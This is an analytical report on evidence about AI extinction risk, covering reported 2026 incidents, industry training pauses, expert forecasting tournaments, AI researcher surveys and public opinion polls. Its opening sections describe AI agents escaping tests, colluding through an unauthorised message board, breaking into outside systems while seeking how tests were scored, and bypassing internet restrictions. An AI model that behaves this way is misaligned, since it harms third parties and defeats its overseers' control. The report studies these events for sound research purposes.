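An incident in July 2026 is stronger evidence about unintended aims. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

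METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored, and less to steal the answers.

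This closely resembles the case of the boat that drove in circles to collect points, except that these agents could plan, cooperate and reach other people's computers. It is also relevant to Andreessen's claim that AI cannot have goals because it is not alive. Whether or not the agents felt anything, they chose actions to bring about an outcome that nobody had asked them to pursue, and Hugging Face suffered a real attack.

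On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April. One model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The company said the tests had been set up wrongly, so these cases may be evidence of careless testing more than of models with strange aims. If a tester tells an agent to attack a practice target and accidentally leaves it connected to a real one, much of the fault is the tester's, though that makes little difference to the people whose systems the agent enters.

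Only one of these results has a proper comparison. It comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in an entirely simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

This counts against Hoffman's hope that larger models will be easier to align. But completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness, so the older model may have tried just as often and failed more. Either way, the newer model would do more damage given the chance. The public version has filters that the tested version lacked, so the result is better evidence of how the model behaves than of the danger its customers face.

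### How far the incidents support fears of extinction

Together, these cases are strong evidence that misalignment is real. Systems built by leading companies have attacked outsiders without being told to. In one case, a group of agents did so together, and their developer did not notice for about a week.

The attacks are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were seeking information about a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they had a longer-term plan or wanted lasting power. The reported damage was to computers and data, and people discovered and stopped the attacks. An AI that could kill everyone would have to be far more capable, pursue its goal for longer, and defeat people who were trying to switch it off.

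Most people who study these systems would have expected some incidents of this kind whether or not AI will eventually be catastrophic, because systems that learn by trial and error often find unwanted ways to score well. If someone thinks the incidents were one and a half times as likely in a world where AI causes human extinction as in one where it doesn't, they should raise a 4% estimate of extinction only to about 6%. Someone who had been sure that machines could never act this way should change their mind by much more.

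Narayanan and Kapoor expected badly behaved systems to fail in trials before anyone gave them important work, and these systems did fail in trials. But their argument assumed that systems could fail safely there, and in July the trial itself caused the harm. As systems become more capable, companies will need better containment to find out whether they are dangerous.

### The pauses

The incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training, which many people had thought commercially impossible. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its trial-and-error training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

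OpenAI halted some of its work again in September. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in tests.

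The August pauses are over. OpenAI's September pause was still open-ended as of early October, and the company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The rest of the industry carried on, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing a new model on 30 September.

These pauses are close to the kind that Bostrom prefers, in which a leading company gives up some of its lead to take precautions. They probably did little to hinder medical researchers, since OpenAI's older models remained available, but a long pause across the whole industry would hinder them more. Because the pauses were voluntary, the companies can end them when they choose, perhaps under pressure from a rival that never paused.

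### Who keeps the record

Most of this evidence depends on data from the companies whose products it concerns.

| Finding | Compared with | Who measured it | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% fewer injury crashes | Human drivers in the same areas | Waymo | Waymo and police records |
| 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police | Human drivers in the same areas | IIHS | Company crash reports, Waymo's mileage and records of human crashes |
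| Three times as many papers | Scientists who don't use AI | Hao and colleagues | Databases of published papers |
| Young people's employment 19% lower | People of the same age in less exposed jobs | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP's payrolls |
| Spying on about 30 organisations | Nothing | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Nothing | OpenAI and METR | Mainly OpenAI's systems |
| Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs | An older model | AI Security Institute | The institute's own tests |

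Driverless car companies have to report crashes to the American government, but not how far their cars drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 crashes involving cars from its rival Cruise that were serious enough to report to the police, but without the mileage they couldn't tell whether that was a lot. Cruise's owner, General Motors, closed its robotaxi business in December 2024, about a year after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The excellent record of driverless cars therefore comes from the company that did best, and someone deciding whether to allow a new competitor can't assume that it will match Waymo.

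Harms also come to light unevenly. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face noticed it and disclosed it. Anthropic found its own break-ins, some of them months after they happened. Companies that run a model on their own computers can watch for spies, as Anthropic did, but nobody can watch an open model that a criminal has downloaded. Slow, scattered harms produce no incident at all. For example, a graduate who never gets an interview doesn't know whether AI was the reason.

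The real harm is not always larger than the known harm, though. A break-in by a swarm of AI agents makes headlines around the world, while people who escaped injury because a Waymo braked in time never find out that it protected them. AI companies may also benefit from frightening stories, because a model that can break into banks sounds powerful enough to be worth paying for.

Governments could correct some of this cheaply by requiring every driverless car company to publish its mileage and every AI company to report serious incidents within a few days, as airlines already do for accidents. The IIHS researchers spent much of their time deleting duplicate reports and guessing which minor crashes a person would have reported, work that better forms would have made unnecessary. David Harkey, the institute's president, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale,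 but warns that the present reporting system isn't good enough to show whether they will stay safer as the fleet grows.

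## What experts and the public expect

Crash records and laboratory trials can't measure the chance that AI will kill everyone, so people who want a number usually ask experts. Many of the figures in the earlier calculations, including Ord's, are expert opinions. Surveys of the public are useful because, although most people know little about how AI works, they can say which risks they would accept, and they would share the consequences.

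### A tournament on the end of the world

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, began a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, 169 people took part. Eighty were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. They made their first forecasts alone. Then they argued online, first in teams of their own kind and later in mixed teams, and read another team's arguments before giving their final answers. These were the medians:

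| Group | Extinction by 2100 from AI | Extinction by 2100 from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% |

By the experts' estimates, AI accounts for half of the total risk of extinction, compared with 38% by the superforecasters' estimates.

These shares are rough, because each figure is the median answer to a separate question, and medians don't have to add up. But participants thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than any other single danger. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. With either pair of figures in the total-risk formula, an AI that removed every other risk would break even by 2100, sooner than with Ord's estimates. However, like Ord's 10%, these figures are too low for a world that builds superintelligence.

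Months of argument had changed few minds, so in spring 2023 the organisers tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the two groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous, as it was between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics.

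Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and on distant questions the organisers rewarded participants partly for guessing what others would answer, which may encourage conventional forecasts. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on short-term questions, and that skill may not extend to 2100. Still, even their 0.38% estimate amounts to about 32 million expected deaths among people alive now, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is imaginary.

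### What AI researchers think

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before the incidents of 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and the mean estimate was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The question covers loss of control as well as extinction, so the estimates should be higher than the tournament's.

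The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, about a year later, but researchers' fears probably rose much less. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, barely enough to put the median there.

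Many researchers are both hopeful and afraid. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that machines better than people at everything were more likely to have good effects than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad result such as extinction. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that when the news site Cybernews put a similar question to 103 researchers in October 2026, about 48% expected AI's long-run effect to be good and 29% expected it to be bad. A sample that small can easily be off by ten points.

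AI Impacts also asked which pace of development would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years. A third chose a faster pace, a third a slower one, and most of the rest the current one. Since about half of them put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, at least about one in six must see a danger that large and still not want AI to slow down. Some may agree with Bostrom that the benefits are worth the risk, while others may think slowing down wouldn't make AI any safer.

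Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions came from an “AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective”. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigned three versions of the extinction question at random, and the median was 5% or 10% for each. Small changes in wording therefore made little difference, but all three versions mentioned extinction. Portfolio reports that when a different survey let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can give a danger a 10% chance when asked about it and rarely think of it otherwise.

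It is also hard to know how typical the respondents are, because AI Impacts got replies from only 10% of the people it invited. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk negligible, the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more would be about 5% instead of 51%. That is an extreme assumption, and in 2023 most of the groups the organisers could compare had replied at similar rates, but they couldn't check whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions from those who did.

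Self-selection can greatly affect survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who were asked a slightly reworded version of the same question. Before the event began, their median answer was around 50%, ten times that of AI researchers in 2023.

The AI Impacts survey may miss some worried people too. Researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to, so fewer of them were invited. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, one of these companies, said in September 2026 that the risk from present models was low but that he saw more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. However, people who choose to work on safety are likely to be more worried than their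 colleagues.

Most researchers worry more about nearer dangers. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their three greatest worries for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, followed by concentrated power with 24% and disinformation with 22%. All three existed before AI, so an optimist could say that experts mostly fear old dangers in a new form, though the ranking doesn't show how much AI adds to them.

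### How good are the forecasts?

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts put the chance at about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

AI researchers have repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. AI Impacts asks them when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. But when the group asked about occupations instead of tasks, the latest answer was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought carefully about at least one of the questions.

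The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts in a project called LEAP. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it comes this century. The institute's demanding definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

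Surveyors can also misread the answers. One LEAP question asked panellists to predict what share of their fellow members would eventually say that a scenario had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of the scenario, then revised its report after a reader pointed out the mistake, according to the updates to its *Introducing LEAP*. The two numbers can be very different, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

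The forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, which is a reason to expect both *A* and *sB* to be larger than they thought. A system that does better than expected at research could be more dangerous, but it could also find cures sooner. The institute found no clear link in the tournament's early results between how accurate people had been and how worried they were, so the forecasters' record doesn't show whose estimate of extinction to believe.

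### More use and more worry

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Public opinion of AI has not improved with use. More people expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one, and majorities thought it was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, while 5% expected it to create more.

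Americans have been most hopeful about AI in medicine, which fits the optimists' argument that people welcome AI when they have a serious problem for it to solve. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2024, 44% expected AI to improve medical care and 19% expected it to make care worse, while only about a quarter expected it to improve education or how people do their jobs. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that in June 2026 Americans were split on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' health, and that young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022. Twice as many people were uncomfortable as comfortable with using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. They objected mainly to AI working without human review, which neither the Swedish nor the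 Kenyan trial tested.

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public is. In surveys that Pew published in 2025, 56% of American experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. For medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected a positive effect.

Experts know more than the public about what AI can do. Members of the public in the LEAP surveys expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. People who expect AI to achieve little have less reason to tolerate its dangers. But experts also chose to work on AI and are well paid for it. They can't work out who will gain from AI just by knowing how it works, and a translator or an illustrator may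 understand its effect on her own income better than they do.

A YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025 found that 53% of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can rationally use a helpful product made by an industry they fear, since one person's boycott would make no difference to the danger.

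But the 53% shouldn't be taken as a forecast. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. AI has become much more powerful since then, and some people have surely changed their minds. The two questions also differ, since a person can think AI is dangerous and still think nuclear war is more so. And when someone tells a pollster that the end of the world is "somewhat likely", they may just mean they don't like where things are going.

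### Are people with worse problems more hopeful?

If optimists are right that people should judge AI against life without it, people in poorer countries, who face more disease and poverty, should welcome it more. Many do. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using an Ipsos survey from 2024, found that 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand saw more benefits than drawbacks in products that use AI. The figure was 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

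Concern about AI does not consistently rise with a country's wealth. In Pew's 2025 surveys of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, but so were about half in Brazil, which is much poorer. The share was lowest, at 16%, in South Korea, a rich country where people live longer than almost anywhere else.

Ipsos also surveys people online. It warns that in countries such as Indonesia, where many people have poor internet access, its respondents are wealthier, better educated and more urban than the general population. The hopeful Indonesians in its sample may therefore be better off to begin with than most Indonesians.

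A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. In a 2018 survey of Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that 59% of people earning over $100,000 a year supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those earning under $30,000. The baseline theory predicts the opposite. Poorer workers may have been less supportive because they expected to lose their jobs or doubted that they would share in the gains.

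Americans over 65 were about as likely as those under 30 to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, although by Bostrom's reasoning old people should be the keenest on it because they have the least time to wait for a cure. Polling gives slightly more support to another part of his argument, that the old have less to lose. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of adults under 30 but only 29% of those over 65 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. The two groups differed less on how likely they thought it was. But the question about concern covered extinction from any cause, and older people may be calmer about distant threats in general.

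Other differences could explain why people in much of Asia are more hopeful. In China, incomes have risen greatly within living memory alongside new technology, so people have good personal reasons to expect further gains. The government also controls much of the news they read about AI. Rich countries have more office jobs of the kind language models can do, and their newspapers have given a lot of space to warnings from people in the industry. The worse baseline may still matter, but these surveys can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

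### What chance of disaster would people accept?

In Bostrom's simplest model, a 33% risk of death is acceptable in exchange for 20 more years of life, and up to 97% for 1,400 years. Jones puts the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth alone at 7.7% to 14%. Haggstrom guessed that most people would refuse even 1%. Visitors to the web page *Should we build ASI* vote on whether to build a superintelligence that has a 90% chance of curing all diseases and making everyone fabulously rich, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's model clearly favors building it. Anyone can vote, so the result would be weak evidence of what the public wants.

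National polls usually ask about slowing AI down without stating the odds. The firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico in September 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that 45% to 51% wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue for the benefits. In every country, at least 55% saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity.

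In Britain, 51% wanted a pause, while nearly two thirds saw at least a moderate risk, according to *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026). At least one in ten Britons must therefore have seen such a risk without choosing a pause. But "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so we can't tell from the poll whether these people accept the odds treated as acceptable in Bostrom's models.

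Wording makes a large difference in such polls. Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely American voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. That is well above the support for a pause in Politico's poll. People are naturally more willing to support a pause when they hear it will end once safety rules exist, and the pollster, Data for Progress, is a progressive organisation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says in its headline that most Americans polled the same month wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

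All three polls came out in a month when a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei had called for a slowdown. Public support for delay predates those events. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was provably safe and controllable.

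None of Politico's six countries has the solid majority that Haggstrom asks for, even for continuing to build more powerful AI, a much weaker commitment than accepting a known chance of extinction. People who work on national security had similar doubts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed more than 100 of them with support from the Future of Life Institute and published the results in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Most thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI, according to the think tank's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

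Asking people what risk of extinction they would accept for a given benefit is better than asking whether to pause AI, because it separates how large they think the risk is from how much risk they would accept. Someone may oppose superintelligence because she would refuse a 1% chance of extinction for any reward, because she thinks the chance is 50%, or because she doesn't believe it would bring the promised cures. Pollsters could distinguish these reasons by randomly assigning each respondent a risk and a benefit to assume. For 20 more years of healthy life, one person might consider a 0.1% risk of extinction and another a 10% risk. If most people refused both, Bostrom's models would poorly describe what people alive today want, even though the models count only those people's interests.
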